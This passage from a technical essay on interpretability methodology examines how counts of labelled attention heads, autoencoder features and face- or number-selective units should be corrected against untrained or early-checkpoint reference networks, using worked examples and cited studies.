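The count for the trained models is less certain than the count for the random ones. In the paper's main results, all 175 concepts pass in Qwen and Gemma, and 168 of 171 pass in Mistral, but the average scores (0.85 to 0.88) are higher than in the comparison with random weights. A separate breakdown for Qwen puts 14 concepts below 0.75, which is consistent with the lower average of 0.80 in that comparison. Qwen's trained count is therefore 161 or 175, depending on the measurement, and its chance correction is zero.

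The researchers also searched for groups of words with a shared sign pattern, without using a list of concepts. Starting from 200 words in each random network, they found only one group, in the random Mistral network. It included *widely*, *itched* and *installed*, which have no obvious connection.

These results differ sharply from those of Heap and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find features in random networks that were about as easy to explain as those in large trained models. Random weights keep tokens distinct, so an autoencoder feature can still respond to a single token. But a concept needs many different words to share a sign, and random weights give those words nothing in common.

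### Randomising the target

Some chance references do not change the trained weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a selectivity ratio, which is a head's attention to the target divided by a baseline. The paper defines the baseline as 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. On a 256-token input with one target, a ratio of 30 would then require attention of about 0.12.

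No head could score above 255 on this definition, because its attention to the target cannot exceed 1. Yet the paper reports a previous-token head with a ratio of 27,776 and another with 98 million. Such values are possible only if the baseline is the head's measured attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. With that baseline, a ratio of 30 requires attention to the target of about 0.105, so the choice of baseline makes little difference to heads near the threshold. It could matter more for comparisons with early checkpoints. For Pythia 1B, the study used 32-bit numbers at those checkpoints because some baseline values were too small for 16-bit numbers.

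The paper also calibrates induction scores against a null distribution. For each model, it builds the null from 500 draws of the same ratio, measured at random positions instead of at the token after the earlier copy. It then counts the heads whose induction ratio is above the null's 99th percentile. The table compares these counts with the number of heads above the paper's usual threshold of 50.

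| Model | Heads | Above the null's 99th percentile | Ratio of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | – |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 (18.5%) | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 (25.8%) | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 (4.7%) | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 (27.3%) | 4 |

Here, the chance reference gives a much higher count than the fixed threshold. The 99th percentile is below 2 in every model. A head with a ratio of 2 on 256 tokens gives the target less than 1 per cent of its attention, so most of the 71 heads in Pythia 410M attend to the induction target more than to a random position, but only weakly.

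This null tests whether a trained head attends more to the induction target than to other positions, but it does not measure how many heads would pass in an untrained network. If the researcher recalculates the percentile for the untrained network, about 1 per cent of its heads should pass, because an untrained head has not learned to treat the token after a repeat differently from any other.

The paper's earlier finding that 17 to 19 per cent of heads do specialised work depends heavily on how many heads the study examined. It took the 30 highest-ranked heads of 144, or the 80 highest-ranked of 384, and counted those that matched any of six attention patterns. Both cut-offs are 20.8 per cent of the heads, and 81 to 93 per cent of the selected heads matched a pattern, so the result had to be about 17 to 19 per cent. The paper treats 18.1 and 18.5 per cent as independent support for this finding,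 but the null-based count covers only induction. In the three larger models that count ranges from 4.7 to 27.3 per cent, so the paper limits its claim to models of similar design and size.

### Applying the corrections

The next table shows the results of applying subtraction and the mixture correction to several of these counts. For the null-based counts, the reference rate is the 1 per cent of heads that would pass by chance.

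| Count | Raw rate | Reference rate | Excess rate (points) | Mixture correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter heads, GPT-2 Small | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| Relation heads, GPT-2 XL | 20.8% | 0.4% | 20.4 | 20.5% |
| Discoverable concepts, Mistral 7B | 98.2% | 6.3% | 92.0 | 98.1% |
| Heads above the null, Pythia 410M | 18.5% | 1.0% | 17.5 | 17.7% |
| Heads above the null, OLMo 1B | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3.7 | 3.7% |

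The choice of correction matters most for Mistral. Subtraction removes 6.3 points, but the mixture correction removes 0.1, because almost every concept passes, leaving few that could have passed by chance. In OLMo 1B, the reference rate is only 1 per cent, but correcting for it removes about a fifth of the labels because the raw rate is also low.

### Random parts that do almost as well

The results of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would change much more. That study keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder, in one of three ways:

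- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder does the same for the weights that determine when each feature is active, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The size of the loss depends on the measure. With one type of autoencoder, the fully trained version explained 85 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, the soft-frozen decoder 79 per cent, the frozen encoder 60 per cent and the frozen decoder 58 per cent. The differences were smaller on a test of how well a single feature predicts a property, such as the topic of a news story. In one setting, the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing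 would give 0.50. The paper suggests that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will always contain some that match a property by chance.

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features and then used the description to predict which of 100 text sequences activated it. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would give 0.50. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one. If a researcher labelled every feature that scored above some threshold as interpretable, the two autoencoders would probably get similar numbers of labels, and subtracting the soft-frozen count from the trained count would leave very few.

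Using the frozen encoder as the reference would remove fewer labels. About 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. If, hypothetically, 95 per cent of fully trained features did too, the excess would be 65 percentage points, and the mixture correction would give (0.95 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 93 per cent.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move a soft-frozen direction a long way towards a useful one. Subtracting the decoder's score would therefore remove some of what the autoencoder learned, as well as what random directions provide.

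The study also used artificial data with 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the features, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.8. Another type recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the true features.

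Counts based on fitted probes can fall to zero. In the Dead Salmons experiment on film reviews, comparing BERT with randomised networks would reduce the number of layers with evidence of learned sentiment from all to none.

### Counts and scores during training

A random reference cannot show how much a count varies between trained models. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* provides an example. Its models generate 16-frame videos, and some of their heads only move information between frames. The study scores each of these heads by

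1 − (entropy of its attention over the frames ÷ log 16),

averaged over its inputs. The score is 0 for even attention and 1 for attention to a single frame. A head counts as specialised if its score rises by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints and its rise also passes a statistical test.

In two runs of a 1.03-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, 75 and 26 of the 588 heads met this rule. In a third run, 23 did. Many heads rose by close to 0.1, so small differences between runs moved them across the threshold. Subtracting the same reference count from two runs would increase their relative difference. With a hypothetical reference count of 10, the ratio between 75 and 26 would grow from 2.9 to 4.1. A researcher who wants to estimate how many heads in a given architecture specialise therefore needs several trained models as well as several untrained ones.

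The heads that qualified also differed between runs. Nine positions in the network qualified in both of the first two runs, compared with 3.3 expected if the positions were random. Six of the nine were in the first block of layers, and within that block the overlap was no greater than chance.

The study measures each rise from step 1,000, so it lacks a true step-0 reference. It would miss a head that specialised before then and changed little afterwards. In one run of a 760-million-parameter model, the average score fell from 0.252 at step 1,000 to 0.110, although the 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. A researcher who labelled every head above a fixed score could have found more heads at step 1,000 than at the end, which would make the excess rate negative.

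Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia models plots scores from the earliest checkpoints onward but gives no number for step 0. On a 20-token sentence, an untrained head with even attention would score 0.137. The study tracks the highest score among a model's heads instead of counting heads above a threshold. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

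A constant chance level would not affect the estimate of when the heads form. Trott bases that estimate on how quickly the highest score rises relative to the logarithm of the training step, and a constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The peak score would still include the constant. Trott found higher peaks in larger models, but these models also have more heads, which may explain part of the difference. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, even when all the heads come from the same distribution.

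### What decides whether a count shrinks?

How strict a threshold is depends mostly on how far it is above the score expected by chance. Fittschen and colleagues require a score of 0.5 for a previous-token head. On their 256-token inputs, evenly spread attention scores 0.02, so the threshold is 25 times the chance level and an untrained network should get almost no labels. The threshold of 3 in *The Anxiety of Influence* is much lower relative to its baseline, but it works in GPT-2 Small because no head has a ratio between 2.7 and 51. In the video models, many heads are close to the threshold, so a small change in the threshold or the scores can change the count substantially.

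The same threshold can be strict or lenient depending on input length. On eight-token inputs, a previous-token threshold of 0.5 is only about twice the chance level. Short inputs also explain the high prefix-matching scores that Aoyama and colleagues found in models without induction heads.

The reference rate depends on the kind of probe. An untrained head has few ways to pass a fixed score for one attention pattern, and MAPS requires a head to promote particular words out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A fitted probe or an autoencoder can adapt to whatever information random weights preserve, so its reference rate is usually higher.

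A fixed test can also have a high reference rate if it accepts any detectable difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues use such a test to check whether neurons respond differently to common and rare words, so their neuron count is among the most likely to shrink after comparison with an untrained network.

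## When does the correction remove too much?

Subtracting the reference rate removes too much when it discounts components that do perform the behaviour. This can happen when the untrained network actually has the property the probe tests for, so its labels are correct. Training can also change how often components that don't perform the behaviour pass the test. The reference rate then no longer applies to the trained model, and the correction can be too large or too small.

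### Structure that comes from the architecture

Even before training, a transformer preserves each token's identity from layer to layer. Its causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, also provides information about position. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so at position t it takes about 1/t of its output from the first token, or about 1/10 at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. If every text opens with the same start token, a fitted probe could use that token's share to estimate position, even in a model with no position encoding, although it would struggle to tell position 100 from 101. The probe's success would not be luck, because the information is there and later layers could use it.

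Random layers can also turn an input into useful features. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, cite early work on image networks in which a simple classifier using features from one random layer did about as well as fully trained networks. To test how much a transformer can do with random layers, they froze the layers of a two-layer model at their initial weights and trained only the embeddings and the output matrix. The table shows median test accuracies in per cent for this model, for one in which they trained only the output matrix, and for a fully trained model. All three have vectors of 1,024 entries.

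| Task | Embeddings and output trained | Only output trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100 | 17.7 | 100 |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100 | 27.3 | 100 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

The model in which only the output matrix was trained is the closest to a step-0 checkpoint with a fitted probe, and it did badly on three of the four tasks. Random layers can therefore carry out these computations, but only when their inputs are in a suitable form. Zhong and Andreas explain that training the embeddings moves the vectors into a small set of directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right answer. Wider models have more directions to choose from, and with vectors of 16 entries the same method reached only 1.3 per cent on modular addition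 and 7.5 per cent on finding the marked value.

In the marker task, the random heads showed attention patterns like those of induction heads. A first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the value the model had to output. It would be fair to call the second head an induction head, as a description of where it attends, and to say that training produced the pattern, although training never changed the head's own weights. A step-0 reference would probably not remove this label, because the pattern depends on the learned embeddings.

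### Face-selective units in untrained vision networks

The clearest evidence that untrained components can have a property comes from image recognition. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, applies small filters at every location in an image, and each filter at each location counts as a separate unit. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to the other pictures, at a significance level of 0.001.

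In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last filter layer passed, or 0.58 per cent. If no unit distinguished faces from other pictures, a two-sided test at this level would wrongly label about 22 as preferring faces, so chance accounts for less than a tenth of the labels. The count had a standard deviation of 63 across networks, compared with about 16 if the units were independent, so the reference rate from a single untrained network could be far from the average.

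Baek and colleagues also found that the units responded more strongly to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and more strongly to faces than to other pictures in four image sets not used to select the units. A classifier that used 465 face-selective units detected faces about as well as one that used every unit in the layer. The researchers also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 other kinds of object, mostly those with simple shapes that differed clearly from the rest. The reference rate therefore depends on the category.

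In a later reply, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) argue that such units emerge only with training. They tested 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random seeds each). They labeled a unit only if it responded more to one category than to every other, with a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) above 7. No untrained network met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes, while all of the trained networks they tested did. At a threshold of 3, some untrained units passed, but their preferences did not hold consistently for new pictures.

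Much of this disagreement comes from the threshold. A significance level of 0.001 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.3, so Baek and colleagues' threshold is close to the looser of the two thresholds that Dipani and Ratan Murty tried. Untrained networks seem to have units with a weak preference for faces but none with a very strong one. With the strict threshold, the reference rate is zero and the correction removes nothing. The two studies still differ on how well the weak preferences generalise, and they used different pictures and different rules for selecting units.

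Baek and colleagues counted 4,267 face-selective units in untrained networks and 3,585 in networks trained on a large collection of photographs with face pictures added, a drop of 16 per cent. The trained networks were nevertheless better at detecting faces, and their remaining face-selective units were more selective. The researchers suggest that training sharpened the strongly tuned units and removed the weakly tuned ones. Subtracting the untrained count from the trained count would give a negative result, which could be misread as evidence that training on faces destroyed face selectivity.

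Training on the photographs without the added face pictures led to almost the same count, 3,561 units, but the units were less selective than before training. The number of units above a fixed threshold did not reflect this difference, and neither would any correction based on that number. Comparing the distributions of scores would have shown it.

### Number-selective units and a test that more data makes harder

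A similar argument concerns units that respond to the number of objects in a picture. Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6 per cent of the 37,632 units in the last filter layer of an object-recognition network were number-selective. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the same network with random weights and found that 12.8 per cent of its units were number-selective. The excess rate is −3.2 percentage points, and the mixture correction gives (0.096 − 0.128) ÷ (1 − 0.128) = −3.7 per cent.

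The test used pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, which varied the dots' size, spacing and shape. A unit was number-selective if

- its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01);
- its response did not differ significantly between styles (p > 0.01);
- the effect of number did not differ significantly between styles (p > 0.01).

Zhang and Wu attribute the labels to the small number of pictures, seven for each combination of number and style. With 20 pictures per combination, about 2 per cent of the units in the object-trained network passed, and with 80 none did. The share in the untrained network also fell sharply.

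Sampling noise alone does not explain these results. If a unit's response had nothing to do with number or style, its chance of passing would be about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 1 per cent, however many pictures the researchers used. The observed shares were about ten times higher at first and then fell below 1 per cent. The second and third conditions probably explain the fall, because with more pictures the test can detect a slight response to the size or shape of the dots, which disqualifies the unit. Most of the original labels therefore went to units that responded to number and slightly to something else.

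Those labels were false in both networks if "number-selective" means that a unit responds to number alone, but many of them may have been true if it means only that the unit carries information about number. KAIST's *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), which summarizes a study from the same university as the work on faces, supports the weaker claim. The researchers found that the units' responses were enough to judge which of two pictures had more dots, even when the total area of the dots suggested the wrong answer. They traced the selectivity to earlier units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number of dots. Random connections combine these units, and some of the combinations respond most to a number in between.

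*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an early version of that work, shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet instead of drawing new ones and also found number-selective units, so the effect does not depend on one way of building the reference. Untrained units still differ from trained ones. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the untrained units' preferred numbers lay mostly at the two ends of the range, and that their responses varied more than those of units in the object-trained network.

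Zhang and Wu also trained the network to name the number of dots, which it did with 95.6 per cent accuracy. In this network, 68.4 per cent of the units passed the test, and about 60 per cent still passed with 100 pictures for each combination. For the smaller set of pictures, the mixture correction gives (0.684 − 0.128) ÷ 0.872 = 63.8 per cent. The untrained reference therefore hardly changes this count, although it cancels the count for object recognition.

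### When to keep the labels that untrained networks share

A researcher who claims that training produced a behaviour should subtract the labels that an untrained network also gets. If a network with random weights has 250 face-selective units, finding 250 in a trained network is no evidence that training creates them. For this claim, it doesn't matter why an untrained unit passes the test, because training didn't produce its label.

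The correction removes too much when the question is what a component does in the trained network. To find out which units a network uses to detect faces, or which heads carry information about position, a researcher should keep components that already had the property before training. The researcher still has to remove labels that result from luck or a poor test, and new inputs can help to separate these from real properties. A unit should keep its face label if it still prefers faces when tested on new ones, whatever the origin of that preference, and lose the label otherwise.

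For some research questions, the untrained count is itself the finding. Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether face selectivity in the brain could arise without visual experience, so their main result was the 250 face-selective units in an untrained network. Zhang and Wu used the same kind of count as evidence that a test was flawed. Both uses are legitimate, so a paper that reports a corrected rate should state which claim the rate supports.

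### When training changes the false-label rate

The mixture correction assumes that trained components that don't perform the behaviour pass the test as often as untrained components do. The two constructed cases below show what happens when this assumption is false. In both cases, 20 per cent of the heads perform the behaviour, and all of those heads pass the test.

| | Attention moves to the first token | Attention becomes sharper |
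|---|---|---|
| Share of heads that perform the behaviour | 20% | 20% |
| Reference rate | 30% | 2% |
| False-label rate in the trained model | 5% | 15% |
| Raw rate | 20 + 80 × 0.05 = 24% | 20 + 80 × 0.15 = 32% |
| Excess rate | −6 points | 30 points |
| Mixture correction using the reference rate | −8.6% | 30.6% |

In the first case, subtraction removes every head that performs the behaviour and gives an impossible answer. In the second, a third of the heads left in the corrected count do not perform the behaviour. The mixture correction is slightly further from the truth in both cases because it relies on the same assumption. If it used the actual false-label rates, 5 and 15 per cent, it would give exactly 20 per cent in each case.

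If p is the true share, f the false-label rate in the trained model and r the reference rate, then

excess rate − p = (1 − p)f − r.

The first case gives 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.26, so the excess rate is 26 percentage points too low. The second gives 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.10, so it is 10 percentage points too high.

Both changes are plausible in language models. On eight-token inputs, an untrained head with even attention has a previous-token score of 0.245 and passes a threshold of 0.20. Suppose training makes the head put 80 per cent of its attention on the first token and spread the rest evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, including the first. At the second position, the previous token is the first token, so the head scores 0.9. At each later position t, it scores 0.2/t. The average is (0.9 + 0.244) ÷ 7 = 0.163, so the head no longer passes. First-token heads are common in trained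 models, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues' counts.

With longer inputs, the correction can instead remove too little. On 64 tokens, a head with even attention scores 0.059 and fails. A trained head that attends equally to the current token and the three before it scores 0.26 and passes, although it doesn't favor the previous token. An untrained network would rarely contain such a head, so its reference rate would not account for this source of false labels.

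### What a negative rate reveals

A negative corrected rate can suggest that the reference does not fit. The raw rate is p + (1 − p)f, so apart from chance variation it cannot be lower than f, and a reference rate of 30 per cent cannot equal f when the raw rate is 24 per cent.

Chance variation can be large, however. In a model with 144 independent heads, a gap of 6 points is 8.6 heads. If no head performed the behaviour and both true rates were 30 per cent, the difference between the trained count and the average of ten untrained counts would have a standard deviation of 5.8 heads. A gap of 8.6 heads would therefore be unremarkable. In a model with 1,200 heads, such as GPT-2 XL, the same 6 points would be 72 heads and the standard deviation would be about 17. If the heads were close to independent, that gap would be strong evidence against the assumption that no head performed the behaviour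 and both true rates were 30 per cent.

When the correction removes too little, there is no such warning sign. An excess rate of 30 points looks plausible even when the true share is 20 per cent, and we cannot detect the error from the raw and reference rates. Adding more untrained networks would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong reference rate more precise.

### A test that every untrained head passes

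*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which untrained scores start near the top of the scale. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two puzzles to find out whether each head attends to positions or to symbols. In one puzzle, the model has to jump back the number of places given by numbers in the sequence. In the other, it has to look for an earlier letter, and letters in the sequence specify which one.

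Their scores measure what happens to a head's attention when two earlier tokens swap places. Let the attention on the two positions be (a, b) before the swap and (c, d) after it. The scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and lower for lists in different proportions:

- the positional score compares (c, d) with (a, b), and is high if the attention stays where it was;
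- the symbolic score compares (c, d) with (b, a), and is high if the attention follows the tokens.

The full scores average over many swaps and give more weight to swaps between tokens with very different amounts of attention.

In a constructed example, a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one position and 0.1 on another, and swapping the symbols at those positions leaves both amounts unchanged. Its positional score is 1, and its symbolic score is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.25. A head with even attention scores 1 on both, because the two positions get equal attention before and after the swap. The formal definitions from Urrutia and colleagues also count a perfectly even head as both positional and symbolic, because its attention depends on neither position nor symbol. They found that both scores started high in their models, and they attribute this to the nearly even attention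 that random weights produce.

Suppose a researcher labelled a head positional whenever its positional score was above 0.9. At step 0, all 12 heads could pass, giving a reference rate of 100 per cent. If 5 of the 12 were clearly positional after training and the rest no longer passed, both corrections would miss those five heads. The excess rate would be 42 − 100 = −58 points, and the mixture correction would be undefined because it would divide by 1 − 1 = 0.

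Urrutia and colleagues avoid this by counting only "pure" heads, which have one high score and one low score. A head that attends evenly fails this test, so the reference rate should be close to zero, leaving little to subtract. The stricter label was also informative, since accuracy reached its maximum only once pure heads had formed, and the number puzzle needed both kinds of pure head while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads. When untrained components pass because the score does not distinguish even attention from the behaviour, changing the label is better than correcting the count.

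### Matching the sharpness of attention

If the reference fails because trained attention is sharper, a researcher can sharpen the untrained network's attention, for example by multiplying its attention scores by a constant before the softmax. The constant is adjusted until the average attention entropy matches the trained model's. This is more direct than matching the size of the weights, which Heap and colleagues suspected of causing some of the differences they found.

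Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tried matching entropy in tabular foundation models, which predict a value for a new row of a table from rows with known values, such as the price of a house from nearby sales. They asked whether changing one known value, here a sale price, alters how much the others influence the prediction. This measures the whole network, so it tests the reference and not labels on individual heads.

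Nguyen and colleagues compared five trained models with 12 randomly initialised copies of each, on two datasets. They took the second derivatives of each prediction with respect to the known prices and corrected for the way the software rescales those prices. They then calculated the share of the prediction's curvature that could not arise if the model transformed each price separately and added the results. This score runs from 0 to 1. Every prediction from a trained model scored at least 0.295, and no prediction from a random copy scored above 0.034.

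They then matched the attention entropy of three random copies of each of two models to that of the trained versions. The score rose to only 0.004 in the copies of TabPFN-v2.6, but to 0.16 in the copies of TabICL-v2, almost five times the highest score of any unmatched copy. The two trained models averaged between 0.77 and 0.86 on these datasets, so sharper attention explains only a small part of the difference. But at a hypothetical threshold of 0.10, some matched copies of TabICL-v2 could pass, while no unmatched copy would.

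The method did not work for a third model, TabDPT, because rescaling its attention scores failed to reproduce the trained entropy. The result comes from only three copies of each of two architectures. It shows that an ordinary random copy can give too low a reference, by an amount that depends on the architecture.

Another of their measurements shows the opposite problem. They shuffled the known prices and recorded how much each price's influence on the prediction changed. They compared four of the five trained models with the random copies, and all the trained models' results fell within the random copies' range. Any label based on this measure would have a high reference rate, because even an untrained network is a nonlinear function of its inputs.

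Matching entropy controls how concentrated attention is, but not where it goes. If trained non-performing heads concentrate on the first token, a random head with the same entropy will concentrate on whichever tokens its random weights favor. Over many inputs of random tokens, those tokens appear in every position equally often, so the head's average attention to the previous token stays near 1/t. On eight-token inputs, its score would stay close to 0.245, while the first-token head scores 0.163. Matching would therefore leave the first constructed case mostly uncorrected. In the second, it would help if the false labels came from random concentration, but not if they came from a learned preference for recent tokens.

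### Using an early checkpoint as the reference

An early checkpoint can have some of the changes from training that a random network lacks. After a few hundred steps, attention may already be sharper or have started to move to the first token, before the behaviour of interest has formed. In the Pythia models, Trott found selective previous-token heads at around step 1,000, so the checkpoint at step 512 is a natural candidate reference for that behaviour.

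This reference is only useful if the behaviour is absent at the early checkpoint. Suppose that, in the case with sharper attention, 5 per cent of heads already perform the behaviour there and the false-label rate has reached its final value of 15 per cent. The early rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 19.3 per cent. With that rate as the reference, the mixture correction gives (0.32 − 0.193) ÷ (1 − 0.193) = 15.8 per cent. This is too low, but it is closer to the true 20 per cent than the 30.6 per cent obtained using step 0 as the reference.

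The researcher has to choose the checkpoint without knowing when the behaviour formed, because finding that out often requires the labels being checked. A later checkpoint represents trained attention better but contains more heads that really perform the behaviour. Plotting the raw rate at every checkpoint is safer than relying on one. In the case where attention moves to the first token, the rate might fall from 30 per cent to near 5 as evenly spread attention disappears, then rise to 24 as heads learn the behaviour. Subtracting the starting rate from the final one would show only a small decline. The plot would not separate the two changes if they happened at the same time.

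Early checkpoints are also less widely available than random networks. For example, OLMoE's first public checkpoint may come after many induction and previous-token heads have formed. Each training run also provides only one checkpoint per step, so estimating the variation at a given step requires several runs.

### Reporting the raw and corrected rates together

A reader who sees only "−6 points" cannot tell whether few heads passed or the reference was unusually high. With the raw rate of 24 per cent and the reference rate of 30 per cent, the reader can see the problem. The reader can also use them to repeat the mixture correction with other false-label rates, as in the next table for the two constructed cases.

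| Assumed false-label rate | Estimated share if 24% pass | Estimated share if 32% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| 2% | 22.4% | 30.6% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| 15% | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 30% | −8.6% | 2.9% |

Both columns cover a wide range, so the assumed false-label rate largely determines the answer. The choice of reference hardly changes the estimate if the rates from step-0, variance-matched and entropy-matched networks lie between 2 and 5 per cent, but if they range from 2 to 20 per cent, reporting a single corrected figure would overstate the certainty. Even if the references agree, they could all miss a source of false labels that appears only in training.

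### Testing whether components inherit their labels

Rates alone do not show whether the same components pass before and after training. In the running constructed example, suppose 26 of a model's 144 heads have a label at step 0 and 60 do at the end. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share 26 × 60 ÷ 144 = 10.8 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. An overlap of 18 would be more than three standard deviations above that average, which suggests that some labels carried over from step 0.

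The same surplus can appear without any inheritance if both sets of labels are concentrated in the same layers. Suppose the first half of the network, which has 72 heads, contains all 26 early labels and 45 of the 60 final ones. Even if the labels are unrelated within that half, the expected overlap is 26 × 45 ÷ 72 = 16.3 heads. Most of the surplus between two runs of the video-generating models arose this way. A researcher should therefore calculate the expected overlap separately for each layer and add up the results. For units in an image network, the researcher should also check location within the image, since a unit at the edge may respond differently from one at the centre.

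Comparing several training runs is a stronger control. With the ten Pythia runs of the same size, a researcher can compare each final model with its own step-0 checkpoint and with those of the other nine runs. Layer effects should raise the overlap in all ten comparisons, while inheritance should raise it only in the comparison with the model's own checkpoint.

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed individual units through training in this way. They started with an image network that could recognise objects and trained it to name the number of dots in a picture, from one to nine. The starting network was therefore not random, but the same comparison applies. Its four layers are named after brain areas. The first two columns of figures compare units that were number-selective before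 number training with those that were not. The last column, calculated from the study's percentages, covers the units that were selective both before and after this training.

| Layer | Selective before, still selective | Not selective before, became selective | Kept the same preferred number |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 34% | 27% | 43% |
| V2 | 44% | 31% | 39% |
| V3 | 29% | 23% | 21% |
| IPS | 20% | 14% | 15% |

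In every layer, units that were selective before training were somewhat more likely than other units to be selective after it. The comparison is within layers, so differences between layers cannot explain this. But the tendency is weak, and units in the last layer kept their preferred number only slightly more often than expected by chance. About 11 per cent would have kept it if the new preferences were random, and 15 per cent did. When Mistry and colleagues switched off the last-layer units that had kept their preferred number, the network's accuracy did not fall.

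A surplus is also ambiguous in attention heads, because training may leave some heads almost unchanged, and these would keep a false label for the same reason they had it at step 0. An overlap of 18 could therefore consist of heads that performed the behaviour from the start, or of heads that never learned to do anything. Comparing each head's weights and attention patterns at the two checkpoints can show which heads barely changed. An overlap close to 10.8 does not prove that the reference rate is right either, since different heads can pass for different reasons at the beginning and end of training.

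## Does beating the reference show that a component performs the behaviour?

A score above the untrained reference is evidence that training gave a component some property, but it doesn't show that the model uses the component for the behaviour. For example, a head can attend to the previous token without copying anything that later layers use. Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and measuring the effect on the model's output.

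### Ablation and matched random controls

Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative. Zero-ablation sets the output to zero, mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with the component's output on a different input. The researcher then compares the model's accuracy, or the probability it gives to the correct token, with and without the ablation.

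Removing heads at random can also harm a model, so an ablation needs its own chance reference. A matched random control ablates the same number of other heads from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports this comparison for a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four first-layer heads lowered the model's accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while ablating four other heads in that layer left it unchanged.

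To remove a single head, the ablation has to happen before the layer mixes the heads' outputs. In GPT-2 Small, each layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them, so the head's 64 numbers must be set to zero before the multiplication. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing program that set the numbers to zero after the multiplication, which removes a mixture of all the heads' contributions. The effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

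In Huang's test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. For random heads from the same layers, the average was 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five, so the Monte Carlo p-value was 0.001.

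Induction heads perform this task, but three of the five heads are in the first layer and cannot work that way, because an induction head needs information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction, and also measured their effect on simple addition. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but random sets often showed a similar difference (p = 0.078). With 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but perhaps only because they matter for many tasks. An ablation effect therefore can't replace a label, because it does not identify what a head does.

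### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether heads become useful when they acquire their attention pattern. The study used checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and worked as follows:

1. Label the heads at the final checkpoint. A head belongs to a class, such as first-token or previous-token, if its selectivity ratio is at least 30.
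2. Go back to an earlier checkpoint and measure the same heads' selectivity and participation ratio.
3. Zero the outputs of all the heads in the class and measure the change in the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token), its accuracy, and its raw score for the correct token.
4. Repeat this with five random sets of equally many heads.
5. Subtract the random sets' average change from the change for the labelled heads, and divide by the random sets' standard deviation.

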